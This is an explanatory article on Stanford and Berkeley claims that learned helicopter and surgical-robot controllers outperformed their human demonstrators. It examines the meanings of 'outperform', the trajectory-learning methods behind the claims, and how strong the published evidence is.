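# Claims that learned helicopter and surgical-robot controllers outperformed their human demonstrators

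## What was claimed, and what does it mean to outperform a demonstrator?

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming robots in which a person performs a task, a computer records it, and researchers use the recording to build a program that does the task by itself. The approach suits skills that people have but cannot easily write down as rules, such as flying a helicopter. Between 2003 and 2010, researchers at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported several machines that performed better than their demonstrators, although one would expect a machine trained this way to be about as good as the person at best, and probably somewhat worse.

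*Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes the earliest of these controllers, which kept a Yamaha R-50, an uncrewed helicopter about 3.6 metres long, in a steady hover. A human pilot had flown the helicopter for several minutes so that the researchers could model how it responds to its controls. They then plotted half a minute of hovering by the controller against half a minute by a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed, and concluded that the controller flew more stably.

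The Stanford work then moved on to aerobatics with smaller model helicopters. The maneuvers included flips, rolls, loops and the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail pointing at the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) claims in its abstract that the autonomous flights beat the expert pilot's demonstrations in all cases, but its introduction claims only that the computer flew as well as the pilot and often better. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) uses the milder wording.

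The Berkeley paper, *Superhuman performance of surgical tasks by robots using iterative learning* (van den Berg, Miller and colleagues, 2010), describes a surgical robot that learned from recordings of people guiding it through a figure of eight and the kind of two-handed knot surgeons tie when suturing. The robot repeated a smoothed version of each motion at gradually increasing speed. The paper reports that the results were smoother than the human-guided motions and 7 to 10 times faster than the best of them.

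### Terms

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives driving as an example of a task whose goal is hard to write down, because a driver has to balance several aims. Parking has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a driver reverses into a kerbside space ten times while a computer records the car's movements and the driver's steering and pedal use. Each recording is a *demonstration*, and the driver is the *demonstrator*. Researchers want a *controller*, a program that reads the car's position, heading and speed many times a second and converts them into steering, accelerator and brake commands.

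The most direct method is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the controller to copy what the driver did in each situation, such as how far they turned the wheel at a given distance and angle from the kerb. Cloning does not require specifying what good parking is.

Other methods give the controller a goal, which may be a *target trajectory* or a *reward function*. A target trajectory is a path of positions, orientations and speeds for the car to follow into the space. A reward function scores behaviour, for instance by taking off points for every second and for every centimetre between the car and the kerb. A *cost function* is the same thing with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Researchers can write the reward function by hand, or they can infer from the demonstrations what the driver seems to be aiming for, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Either way, the controller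 needs a *dynamics model*, which predicts how the car will move under given commands. *Reinforcement learning* searches for a controller that earns a high reward, often by trying variations in a simulator that runs on the dynamics model.

*Apprenticeship learning* covers all the ways of building a controller from an expert's demonstrations, whether these supply the goal, the dynamics model or both. The cases differ on exactly this point. For the hovering helicopter, Ng and colleagues took only the dynamics model from human flight and wrote the cost function themselves:

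$$\alpha_x(x-x^*)^2+\alpha_y(y-y^*)^2+\alpha_z(z-z^*)^2+\alpha_{\dot x}\dot x^2+\alpha_{\dot y}\dot y^2+\alpha_{\dot z}\dot z^2+\alpha_\omega(\omega-\omega^*)^2$$

Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the helicopter's position, $\omega$ is its heading, the dotted letters are its velocities, and the stars mark the desired hover. The researchers chose the weights $\alpha$ to make all the terms roughly the same size, and added a penalty for large control movements. The formula doesn't depend on how well a person hovers, so the human flights could limit the result only through errors in the dynamics model. The aerobatic helicopters and the surgical robot are closer to teaching in the ordinary sense, because their paths came from human performances.

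### Why a copy normally does no better than its teacher

The aerobatics researchers stated the problem themselves. In 2007 Coates, Abbeel and Ng, in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, wrote that learning from an expert's demonstration calls for an essentially optimal expert, because the learned controller can at best repeat the trajectory it was shown. With a single demonstration this is easy to see. If the driver stopped 30 centimetres from the kerb while aiming for 15, nothing in the recording marks the extra 15 as a mistake. A perfect copy also stops at 30, and an imperfect copy adds errors of its own. (Their remedy was to combine several imperfect demonstrations, on the assumption that each goes wrong in a different way.)

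Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* that a clone's added errors can compound over time. A small steering error takes the car to a spot the driver never visited, where the recordings are a poorer guide to the right command, so another error becomes more likely.

A clone trained on many demonstrations can sometimes slightly outperform its demonstrator. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, expect it to match the demonstrator's average performance, or to do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly random. Suppose that parking takes 20 steering decisions and that the driver gets each one right nine times in ten, with independent, random mistakes. The driver then parks without a mistake in $0.9^{20}$, or about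 12 percent, of attempts. A clone that always issues the driver's most common command in each situation would ideally make no mistakes. A clone that reproduces the driver's full spread of choices would still park without a mistake only about 12 percent of the time. If the driver usually turns the wheel too late at one point, the clone that issues the most common command will turn too late there every time.

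Researchers knew well before the helicopter work that a cloned controller could outperform its demonstrator. Bratko (1997), reviewing experiments with cloned controllers for pole balancing, piloting and crane operation, called this the "clean-up effect". It is therefore sensible to assume by default that a copy will not outperform its demonstrator, but this effect is a known exception.

Inferring the driver's goal does not automatically lift the ceiling either. Abbeel and Ng promised a controller that performs close to the expert by the expert's own unknown reward function, which is a promise to match. The reason lies in how their method avoids having to know that function. Assume that the driver's cost is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as seconds taken and centimetres from the kerb, with unknown weights $w_k$. If the controller's expected value on every feature $f_k$ equals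 the average over the $m$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$, then its expected cost equals their average cost too, whatever the weights are:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_k]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_k(\tau_i)\ \text{ for every } k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k f_k\Big]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_k w_k f_k(\tau_i)$$

The guarantee holds whether a driver cares only about speed or only about the kerb, but it ensures no more than average performance.

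### Four meanings of "outperform"

A claim that a controller outperformed its demonstrator can compare the controller with the person's average demonstration, their best demonstration, what they could do under good conditions, or what they were trying to achieve.

Brown and colleagues define the comparisons with the average and the best demonstration exactly. Let $R^*$ be the true reward function, the one the demonstrator is trying to maximise, perhaps without success. The learner never sees it. The *return* of a demonstration $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards for the states $s_t$ it passes through, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

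$$J(\tau\mid R^*)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t R^*(s_t)$$

For a learned controller $\hat\pi$, $J(\hat\pi\mid R^*)$ is the expected return, in effect the average over a great many runs. The learner exceeds the average demonstration if

$$J(\hat\pi\mid R^*)>\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}J(\tau_i\mid R^*)$$

and it exceeds the best demonstration if

$$J(\hat\pi\mid R^*)>\max_i J(\tau_i\mid R^*)$$

If a driver's five parking demonstrations score 50, 60, 60, 70 and 90 out of 100, their mean is 66. A controller that averages 75 beats the average demonstration by 9 points but falls 15 short of the best one. This is an improvement for someone who would otherwise have the driver park the car every day, but someone who could replay the 90-point demonstration gains nothing from it.

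Brown and colleagues' own experiments show the same pattern. In the video game Pong, where the demonstrator was a partly trained game-playing program, the demonstrations averaged 3.7 points and the best scored 14.0. A behavioural clone averaged 8.6, which is above the demonstrator's average but well below its best. The lead over the average is less certain than it looks, because the clone's scores had a standard deviation of 9.5 and the published figure is the best of three training runs.

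Comparison with the best demonstration is a demanding test because it sets the learner's typical run against the demonstrator's luckiest one, and it gets harder with every demonstration added. Comparing best with best favors the machine if it gets more attempts, so a higher top score is then no evidence of greater skill. Suppose the controller and the driver are equally skilled and have the same spread of scores. If the controller parks 100 times and the driver 10 times, the controller has a 100/110, or 91 percent, chance of getting the top score (ignoring ties).

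Neither formula refers to what the person is capable of. A demonstration records what someone did on one occasion with the equipment provided, which can hold them back. Brown and colleagues note that some people perform a task well themselves but struggle to move a robot's arm through it or operate the robot from a distance. This matters most for the surgical robot, because its speed was compared with that of people guiding a robot, not with that of a surgeon tying the same knot by hand. The aerobatics pilot flew by radio control, which is how people normally fly model helicopters, so those demonstrations should be closer to the pilot's real ability. Even so, Abbeel and colleagues typically judged only about five of ten demonstrations to be of reasonably high quality. To show that a machine beats what a person *could* do, researchers would need a separate trial in which the person has familiar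 tools and time to practise, and is asked to do as well as possible on the measure in question.

That last condition matters because people often do not try to do as well as possible. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing a hard task tend to settle for behaviour that is good enough. Its example is a beginner at a lunar-lander task who lands slowly and jerkily but does not crash, and who may be content with that. Formally, a run is acceptable to a person if its cost is below that person's threshold. The threshold and the weights in the cost function are specific to the person and can shift with experience or fatigue. A controller that lands twice as fast has done better by the beginner's own aims only if those aims include speed, and the beginner may never have tried to land quickly.

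A controller can also outscore its demonstrator without getting better at what the demonstrator was trying to do. In the game Q\*bert, the best demonstration available to Brown and colleagues scored 850 points. A controller that they trained on an inferred reward function averaged about 22,500 by exploiting a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points. If the game's score counts as the true reward, the controller easily passes both formal tests. But its score is little evidence of how well it plays the game as the designers intended, and Brown and colleagues left Q\*bert out when they calculated their average improvement.

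### Better on which measure?

Each of the four comparisons needs a stated measure, because changing the measure can reverse the result. Suppose the driver takes 30 seconds to park and stops 15 centimetres from the kerb, while the controller takes 12 seconds and stops 40 centimetres away. To combine speed and precision, someone has to decide how many seconds a centimetre is worth. The controller is 18 seconds faster but stops 25 centimetres farther from the kerb, so it does better overall only if a centimetre is worth less than 0.72 seconds (18/25). A report that mentioned only the 12 seconds would be accurate but would hide the loss of precision.

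Ziebart and colleagues avoid the exchange rate by asking for more. In their definition one run *Pareto dominates* another if it is no worse on any feature:

$$f_k(\text{learner})\le f_k(\text{demonstration})\ \text{ for every } k$$

where the features are costs such as time and distance. If this holds, the learner's total cost is no higher for any set of non-negative weights, so nobody needs to know what the demonstrator cared about, or even whether each demonstrator cared about the same things. A controller that parked in 12 seconds and stopped exactly 15 centimetres out would qualify. One that stopped at 16 would not, however fast it was.

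They then count the share of human demonstrations that a system dominates. In an experiment with people moving a computer cursor to a target, their method dominated 78 percent of demonstrations. A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning dominated 50 percent, or 72 percent after the researchers removed poor demonstrations from its training data. This is a much stricter use of "superhuman" than in the title of the surgical-robot paper, where the claim is based on speed and smoothness. But domination covers only the listed features, so a system can dominate a demonstration while doing worse on something that isn't listed.

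The cases look like this when set out by comparison and measure.

| Case | Human side of the comparison | Measure behind the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering helicopter (Ng and colleagues) | A Yamaha-trained pilot hovering the helicopter | Steadiness of position and velocity |
| Aerobatic helicopters (Coates and colleagues; Abbeel and colleagues) | The expert pilot's own demonstrations | Consistency of the flight path, and the pilot's judgement |
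| Surgical robot (van den Berg and colleagues) | People guiding the robot through the motion | Speed and smoothness |

These measures do not include the success rate, an obvious thing to measure for knot-tying. In *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics*, a talk on both projects, Abbeel (2011) listed among the surgical system's limitations that its skills were specific to the initial conditions and that the robots were "blind". A person can see that the thread has slipped and adjust, but a comparison of speed and smoothness does not measure that ability when the thread always starts in the same place.

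Precision raises a different problem for the aerobatic flights, because measuring distance from a target path requires having one, and nobody had a usable description of the ideal path for a tic-toc. Coates and colleagues repeatedly tried to fly the maneuver along a path they had specified by hand, and failed each time. The path that eventually worked came from the pilot's own imperfect flights.

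## How can a helicopter fly better than the flights it learned from?

Coates and colleagues compared a pilot's imperfect flights to reconstruct the flight the pilot was attempting, and used it as the target trajectory for a controller. To outfly the pilot, the helicopter needs a target that is better than the demonstrations and a controller that follows it closely.

Simply playing back the pilot's stick movements would fail because of gusts and other uncontrollable variables, as Stanford explained in its press release, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008). A helicopter is unstable, so a small disturbance grows unless the pilot or controller corrects it. Controllers trained by behavioural cloning do react to disturbances, but early ones for a small plane failed whenever a disturbance took the aircraft into a state missing from their training data, according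 to *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the helicopter work.

In an earlier Stanford paper, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a pilot's flights to find a dynamics model and a reward function, then computed a controller from them. They wrote the target trajectory by hand and used a single model for the whole maneuver. The controller could perform flips and rolls that Abbeel and colleagues later described as novice-level. The 2008 method learns both the target and a more detailed model from the pilot's own flights of the maneuver.

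### The baseline model and the choice of flights

The work begins with 20 minutes of general flying, in which the pilot makes abrupt movements on each stick while a computer logs the commands and the helicopter's motion 100 times a second. The researchers fit a baseline dynamics model to this log. It predicts the helicopter's accelerations from its current motion and the four commands. For acceleration along the rotor's axis, for example, the formula is

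$$\dot w = (uq-vp) + g_z + A_z w + C_4u_4 + D_4$$

where $w$ is the speed along that axis, $g_z$ is the pull of gravity along it, and $u_4$ is the command that changes the angle of the rotor blades and so the thrust. The flight log determines the constants $A_z$, $C_4$ and $D_4$. The terms in brackets are there because the axes turn with the helicopter ($u$ and $v$ are its forward and sideways speeds, $p$ and $q$ its rates of roll and pitch).

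The formula leaves out the air that the rotor stirs up, which strongly affects the helicopter during aerobatics. Abbeel and colleagues saw errors of up to 3 g in predicted vertical acceleration, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Even an error of 1 g puts the predicted position off by about 1.2 metres after half a second and 4.9 metres after one second. The model is still a useful starting point, and the researchers can reuse it for every maneuver.

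The pilot then flies the maneuver about ten times, and the researchers keep the five or so best flights. In *Trajectory Learning for Highly Aerobatic Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Sevaldson (2012) applied the method to a fixed-wing model plane that can hang vertically from its propeller. Sevaldson picked five of ten hovers by hand, looking for smooth transitions, a nose angle close to vertical for at least 4 seconds, and a steady position.

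Throwing away half the data makes sense here because the method assumes the same amount of noise in every flight and so cannot give a poor flight less weight. If five flights have a typical random error of 2 metres and five others have an error of 4 metres, the average of the five good flights has a random error of about 0.89 metres ($2/\sqrt5$), while the average of all ten has an error of 1 metre. The selection also adds somebody's judgement of which flights were good, which the recordings alone do not contain.

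### Why a plain average fails

Averaging the selected flights moment by moment isn't enough, because no two flights run at the same pace. If one tic-toc is half a swing cycle behind another, the helicopter leans left in one recording when it leans right in the other, and the average shows no swing. A lag of a quarter of a cycle shrinks the averaged swing to about 71 percent of its true size.

Even after the flights are lined up in time, averaging them can produce a flight that is physically impossible. For example, two recordings might show the same thrust at the same moment, but with the helicopter tilted 30 degrees to the left in one and 30 degrees to the right in the other. In the average, the helicopter is upright, but the upward force is only 87 percent of the thrust (the cosine of 30 degrees). In a real upright helicopter, all of the thrust would act upward. A controller told to follow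 the averaged flight therefore could not match its tilt, thrust and acceleration all at once.

### The hidden trajectory

Coates and colleagues therefore assume that all the selected flights are distorted recordings of a single trajectory that nobody has observed. At time step $t$ this hidden trajectory has the value $z_t$, a list of the helicopter's position, orientation, speeds and rotation rates together with the four commands. Flight number $k$ supplies a list $y^k_j$ of the same quantities at each recorded moment $j$. The two are related by

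$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \omega^{(y)}_j$$

The noise term $\omega^{(y)}_j$ covers both sensor errors and the pilot's brief slips. It has a normal distribution with a mean of zero, as do all the other $\omega$ terms below.

The index $\tau^k_j$ gives the point on the hidden trajectory that corresponds to moment $j$ of the flight. The researchers give the hidden trajectory twice as many time steps as an average demonstration, and the index can advance by one, two or three steps between recorded moments. Two steps is the normal pace, one step means the pilot is flying that part of the maneuver at half speed, and three means the pilot is flying it one and a half times as fast.

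The term $\delta^k_j$ is the flight's *drift*. Even an expert finds it hard to keep a helicopter over one spot during aerobatics, and a helicopter that is 3 metres too far east now will still be about 3 metres too far east a moment later. If the method treated each of those moments as an independent error, a hundred of them would look like strong evidence that the maneuver belongs 3 metres to the east. The drift term instead lets each flight wander slowly away from the hidden trajectory, by small random steps:

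$$\delta^k_{t+1} = \delta^k_t + \omega^{(\delta)}_t$$

The researchers apply drift only to position.

Physics enters through a rule for how the hidden trajectory develops from one step to the next:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + \beta_t + \omega^{(z)}_t, \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \omega^{(\beta)}_t$$

Here $f$ is the baseline model and $\beta_t$ is a *bias*, a correction for errors that the baseline model makes at that point in every flight. If the real helicopter always accelerates upwards 1 g less than predicted when it pulls out of a dive, the bias corrects for the difference. Because of this rule, the result must be something the helicopter could approximately fly. Without the bias terms, Sevaldson's algorithm could not recover the plane's intended trajectory.

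The last equation lets people add what they know about the maneuver:

$$\rho_t = \rho(z_t) + \omega^{(\rho)}_t$$

The function $\rho(z_t)$ gives a feature of the hidden trajectory, such as the helicopter's position, and the expert supplies the value $\rho_t$ that the feature should have. The variance of $\omega^{(\rho)}_t$ represents how much to trust that value.

### Fitting the model to the flights

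Combining the flights requires knowing which moments correspond, but matching the moments requires a trajectory to match them to. The fitting procedure gets around this by starting from a rough guess and improving each part in turn:

1. Spread the moments of each flight evenly along the hidden trajectory, and give the noise terms and the three step sizes default values.
2. Compute the most probable hidden trajectory with an extended Kalman smoother.
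3. Re-estimate the noise variances from how far the flights and the model's predictions differ from that trajectory.
4. Match each flight to the new trajectory by dynamic time warping.
5. Re-estimate how often each step size occurs.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the results settle.

A Kalman filter works through a recording from start to finish. At each step it predicts the next state from the dynamics model, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the measurement. For a single quantity, the fraction is $P/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the measurement. If $P$ is 1 and $R$ is 4, the filter moves the prediction a fifth of the way. A Kalman *smoother* adds a second pass from finish to start, so later measurements also improve earlier estimates. The *extended* version handles curved relationships, such as those in helicopter flight, by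 approximating them with straight lines around the current estimate.

Steps 2 and 3 together are an instance of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard way of fitting a model that contains unobserved quantities. It alternates between estimating those quantities under the current settings and choosing the settings that best explain the data. When the researchers fit the variances, they take account of all the trajectories that could underlie the flights. If they instead chose the variances together with a single best trajectory, the procedure could pick a trajectory that obeys the crude baseline model exactly and set the model's error to zero. That solution would get an infinitely high score however poorly it matched the flights.

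*Dynamic time warping* comes from speech recognition, where a program has to recognise a word whether the speaker says it quickly or slowly. Let $Q(s,t)$ be the best score for matching a flight's moments up to $s$ if moment $s$ falls on step $t$ of the hidden trajectory. Then

$$Q(s,t)=\ell(y_s\mid z_t)+\max_{t'\in\{t-1,\,t-2,\,t-3\}}\big[\ell(t\mid t')+Q(s-1,t')\big]$$

where $\ell(y_s\mid z_t)$ is the logarithm of the probability of the recorded values given that match, and $\ell(t\mid t')$ is the logarithm of the probability of advancing from $t'$ to $t$. Once the table of scores is complete, the program traces the best choices back from the end. This saves an enormous amount of work. A flight with 100 recorded moments has 99 advances with three options each, which makes about $10^{47}$ possible alignments, but if the hidden trajectory has 200 steps the table has only 20,000 entries.

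The alignment is only approximately optimal, because the procedure holds the trajectory fixed while it matches the flights. Abbeel and colleagues had no guarantee that this would work, but found that it worked very well. Sevaldson points out another limitation, which is that all the quantities in a flight share the same time indices. As a result, in the plane's hover, one large movement of the wing flaps that control roll stayed out of line with the other flights, although most other quantities matched.

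Roboticists still use the technique. *TSD* (2026) applies dynamic time warping to demonstrations performed at different speeds before training a robot on them. *An Alignment-Based Approach to Learning Motions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a related calculation that uses a robot's movements so far to estimate its progress along the mean of the demonstrations.

The helicopter's fitted trajectory was visibly cleaner than the flights it was fitted to. Its airshow loops were rounder and more alike than the pilot's uneven ones, although the algorithm had no rule that loops should be round.

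### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it keeps

An illustrative example with invented numbers makes it clear where this improvement stops. A helicopter should stay at a fixed point, and we look only at its east-west position at one moment. In each flight it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 metres, independent of the other flights. The pilot also has a habit that puts the helicopter 1 metre too far east every time, which is a shared error. For the average of $n$ flights,

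$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{1^2+\frac{2^2}{n}}$$

A single flight has an RMS error of about 2.24 metres. Averaging five flights reduces the error to about 1.34 metres, averaging 20 reduces it to 1.10, and averaging 100 reduces it to 1.02. No number of flights brings it below 1 metre. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few flights, which helps to explain why about five can be enough.

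The controller adds errors of its own when it follows the averaged path. If these are independent of the errors in the path, the two mean squared errors add. With the five-flight average as its target, the helicopter therefore beats a typical demonstration only if its RMS distance from that target is below about 1.79 metres ($\sqrt{5-1.8}$).

Sevaldson's plane is a real example of shared error. In one test the pilot flew straight and level in an indoor sports dome, and the algorithm inferred a trajectory closer to a straight line than any of the demonstrations. But the dome was small, so at the end of each run the pilot was preparing to turn left. The plane rolled, its nose began to swing left, and it slowed down. Because this happened consistently, the algorithm treated the preparation for the turn as part of straight flight.

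The hover showed the same effect. The plane rolled and turned in a similar way each time the pilot gained control of it in its vertical position, and these movements ended up in the target. Sevaldson suggests that an autonomous controller might not need them and that prior knowledge about the plane's orientation could remove them. He did not build a controller, so nobody tested whether the plane could fly the inferred paths. The experiment is still good evidence about the target, because the unwanted movements are easy to recognise in it.

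The researchers' names for the hidden trajectory are therefore somewhat generous. The 2008 paper mostly calls it "ideal" and the 2010 paper "intended", but without advice the algorithm can find only a physically plausible path that the flights have in common. The more the pilot's errors vary from flight to flight, the more closely this path matches what the pilot intended. Shared errors are quite likely when one person flies the same helicopter repeatedly, because the pilot's habits and the machine's quirks recur.

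### How advice corrects a shared error

Coates and colleagues gave the algorithm the kind of advice that an instructor might give a novice. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs they specified that the helicopter should stay in place:

$$0 = p(z_t) + \omega^{(\rho_0)}$$

where $p(z_t)$ is its position relative to the chosen spot. For the airshow they added that the loops, stall-turns and split-S (a half roll followed by half a loop downwards) should lie in one vertical plane, that the "hurricane", a fast backward circling maneuver, should lie in a horizontal plane, and that a knife-edge, which the helicopter flies on its side, should stay in a vertical plane. The formula for a plane is

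$$c = N^{\top}p(z_t) + \omega^{(\rho_1)}$$

where $N$ is a direction at right angles to the plane and $c$ fixes the plane's location.

In the invented example, the pilot's habit puts the five-flight average 1 metre too far east. Now add the advice that the helicopter should be at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres to allow for the fact that nobody can flip a helicopter perfectly in place. A calculation that weights each piece of information by its apparent precision multiplies the flights' average $\bar y$ by a fraction:

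$$\hat z=\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+2^2/5}\,\bar y\approx 0.24\,\bar y$$

The shared error falls from 1 metre to 0.24 metres, and the RMS error from 1.34 to about 0.32 metres. Advice treated as certain, with a standard deviation of zero, would remove the shared error.

Adding more flights to this simple calculation makes the result worse. With 20 flights the fraction rises to 0.56 and the RMS error to about 0.61 metres, because the formula counts agreement between flights as evidence of the right position, even though that agreement partly reflects the pilot's habit. The full method is less prone to this error because it includes a drift term. Once the advice fixes the path at one spot, the algorithm can treat the one-metre offset to the east as drift in each flight instead of as part of the maneuver.

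Advice helps only where someone can correctly state what a good maneuver looks like. It is easy to specify that a flip should stay in place, but much harder to specify how pitch, thrust and sideways motion should change together during a tic-toc, and the algorithm still depends on the pilot's flights for those details.

### A more accurate model of each moment

The aligned flights also help the controller follow its target. In the first 40 seconds of the airshow, the baseline model's vertical acceleration was wrong by roughly 1 to 2 g. Before alignment, the errors showed no clear pattern, but afterwards they appeared at the same points of the maneuver in every flight. In his talk, Abbeel attributed this to hidden variables, such as air movement and control delays, which tend to repeat when the helicopter repeats a trajectory. He compared the effect to muscle memory.

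So instead of trying to model the air, the researchers fitted a separate local model for each moment of the maneuver. To build the model for time $t$, they weighted every data point from the aligned flights by how close its time $t'$ was:

$$W(t')=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

They typically set $\sigma$ to between 1 and 2 seconds. When $\sigma$ is 1 second, data from one second before or after a given moment get 37 percent as much weight as data from that moment, and data from two seconds away get about 2 percent. The local models have the same form as the baseline model, and the researchers kept them close to it where the data varied too little to determine all the constants.

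The models might have been more accurate if the researchers had also weighted the data by similarity to the helicopter's current state. But the program would then have had to fit models during the flight, and the controller used its model about 52,000 times a second. Because the weights depended only on time, the researchers could compute all the models before the flight.

The pilot's mistakes do little harm when the flights are used to measure how the helicopter responds to commands. A lopsided loop is a poor example to follow, but it still provides good data on those responses. The pilot's skill limits this data only by determining which states the helicopter visits.

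### A controller that replans 20 times a second

The controller's cost function penalises distance from the target state $s^\star_t$, departures from the target commands $u^\star_t$, and commands that change differently from those in the target. Without the last part, it has the form

$$\sum_t (s_t-s^\star_t)^{\top}Q_t(s_t-s^\star_t)+(u_t-u^\star_t)^{\top}R_t(u_t-u^\star_t)$$

where the matrices $Q_t$ and $R_t$ set the weight of each kind of error. If the helicopter's response were linear, a standard calculation called the *linear quadratic regulator* would give the best possible controller. It consists of a rule for each moment that turns any deviation from the target into a proportional correction of the commands.

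A helicopter's response is not linear, so the program approximates it by a linear one around a predicted path, solves that simpler problem, predicts a new path, and repeats. It does this for the whole maneuver before the flight, starting with an artificial model in which the helicopter follows the target automatically and gradually replacing that model with the real one.

Strong wind can push the helicopter so far off course that the linear approximations no longer hold. The controller therefore recalculates its plan 20 times a second, starting from the helicopter's current state and looking 2 seconds, or 40 control steps, ahead. To judge how well the flight would go after those 2 seconds, it uses an estimate computed before take-off. If the new calculation does not converge in time, the controller falls back on the control rules it computed before take-off.

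The 2-second horizon is a compromise. In simulations, 5 seconds would have been ideal because the helicopter usually gets all the way back to its target in that time, but the computer was too slow. In 2 seconds it gets about 80 percent of the way back. Abbeel and colleagues also flew an entire airshow repeatedly with horizons of 2 seconds, 1 second and zero (using only the rules from before the flight). In wind below 5 miles per hour, the helicopter completed the airshow every time, but the total penalty that the controller tries to minimize was significantly higher with the shorter horizons. In wind around 20 miles per hour, the helicopter could fly some maneuvers only with replanning. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed it so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees inward to get back.

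During aerobatics, ground cameras measured the helicopter's position only five times a second, with an accuracy of about 25 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres. Simulations suggested that measurement noise and the delay from filtering the sensor signals hurt the controller's performance more than random disturbances did.

### Learning from the helicopter's own flights

Once the helicopter could fly a maneuver by itself, the researchers added recordings of those flights to the data for the local models. These recordings are especially useful because the controller flies consistently and so collects data close to the target, where it needs an accurate model. In the first airshow, this step reduced the RMS position error from 3.29 to 1.75 metres.

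Between flights, the researchers updated the model and controller but not the target. The updates took seconds, whereas recomputing the target would have taken several minutes, and a tank of fuel lasted only about eight minutes. The extra practice therefore brought the helicopter closer to the existing target but could not correct a mistake in the target itself. With this procedure, the helicopter could learn a new maneuver in under an hour. The surgical robot's iterative learning control also relies on repetition, but it corrects the commands directly.

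### How much of the improvement comes from the pilot?

According to the commentary in Communications of the ACM, the learned reward function defined a much better trajectory than the expert could demonstrate. That explanation is fair for errors that vary between flights, but the improvement did not come only from the pilot's recordings.

| Source of improvement | What it corrects | Where the information comes from |
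|---|---|---|
| Selecting about five flights | Unusually poor demonstrations | Human judgement of the recordings |
| Aligning and combining them | Errors that vary between flights | The demonstrations and the baseline model |
| Advice | Shared errors in features people can describe | Human knowledge stated separately |
| Local models | Wrong predictions of the helicopter's response | The demonstrations, used as physical data |
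| Replanning | Gusts and other deviations during flight | Sensors, computation and the dynamics model |
| Further model learning | Remaining errors in the local models | The helicopter's own flights |

The published experiments do not show how much each factor contributed. The new controller held its position about twice as closely in rolls as the team's earlier one, but the researchers had changed the target and the model at the same time. The tests with different horizons do isolate the effect of replanning, and the repeated airshow isolates the effect of additional data. The 2008 and 2010 papers report no flights without the advice or with a single demonstration as the target, so it is unclear how much reconstructing the pilot's intention improved the actual flights.

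Two later maneuvers depended even more on the researchers. One was "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest aerobatic maneuver. The helicopter flips in place while spinning rapidly about its rotor axis. Abbeel and colleagues had no demonstration of it, so they started with the target for ordinary flips, which the pilot had demonstrated. They removed the direction of the tail from the control problem and set a spin of 320 degrees per second. At that rate the helicopter turns 16 degrees between commands, so they rotated each command by half that angle to compensate.

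The other maneuver was autorotation, an emergency landing without engine power, in which air flowing through the rotor keeps it turning. Shortly before touchdown, the pilot pitches the helicopter back to slow it, which is called the flare. The researchers started from the pilot's best flare but slowed it down so that the helicopter would end with no horizontal speed. The pilot preferred to arrive fast and convert the speed into rotor rotation at the right instant, because he could judge height above the ground more accurately than the computer. The computer could measure rotor speed more accurately and keep it steady during the descent, so it could arrive more slowly. Because the safest landing was different for each, even a perfect reconstruction of what the pilot intended would have given the controller the wrong target.

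## How strong is the evidence that the helicopters outflew their pilots?

The helicopters flew well, but most published measurements, unlike those of the 2003 hover, compare a controller with something other than a pilot.

### The hover of 2003

A hover is easy to judge because the helicopter should stay where it is. Ng and colleagues fitted their dynamics model to 339 seconds of flight by a human pilot and kept another 140 seconds to check its predictions. The model predicted the next movement mainly from recorded moments that resembled the current one.

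The researchers wrote the cost function and decided which measurements should influence which control. A search program then tuned the strength of each connection in a simulator, scoring every candidate controller on 30 flights of 35 seconds each. That is 17.5 minutes of simulated flying per candidate, about three times the length of the recording used to build the model. The program reused the same random numbers for every candidate, so all candidates faced the same disturbances and any difference in score came from the controllers. When the researchers drew new random numbers for each evaluation, the search didn't find a reasonable controller.

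The tuned controller kept the real helicopter stable on its first flight. The 30-second comparison with the Yamaha-trained pilot consists of three graphs for velocity and three for position. Ng and colleagues gave no summary figure, such as the average drift, and did not report the wind or how they chose the two 30-second periods.

A 30-second hover is also a small sample. The on-board computer estimated the helicopter's state 50 times a second, giving 1,500 readings, but neighbouring readings are nearly identical. When Ng and colleagues tuned their model, they allowed for this by leaving out 16 seconds of data around each moment they tested. By that standard, the hover amounts to about two independent samples.

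The conclusion is still believable, mainly because the controller received satellite position estimates with a resolution of 2 centimetres, whereas the pilot of an uncrewed helicopter has to judge its drift by eye. But the conclusion is narrow. The same paper describes three maneuvers from the most advanced class of an Academy of Model Aeronautics competition, including a circle flown with the helicopter's nose always pointing at the centre. Ng and colleagues considered these flights fairly accurate, but they did not plot a pilot's attempts beside them.

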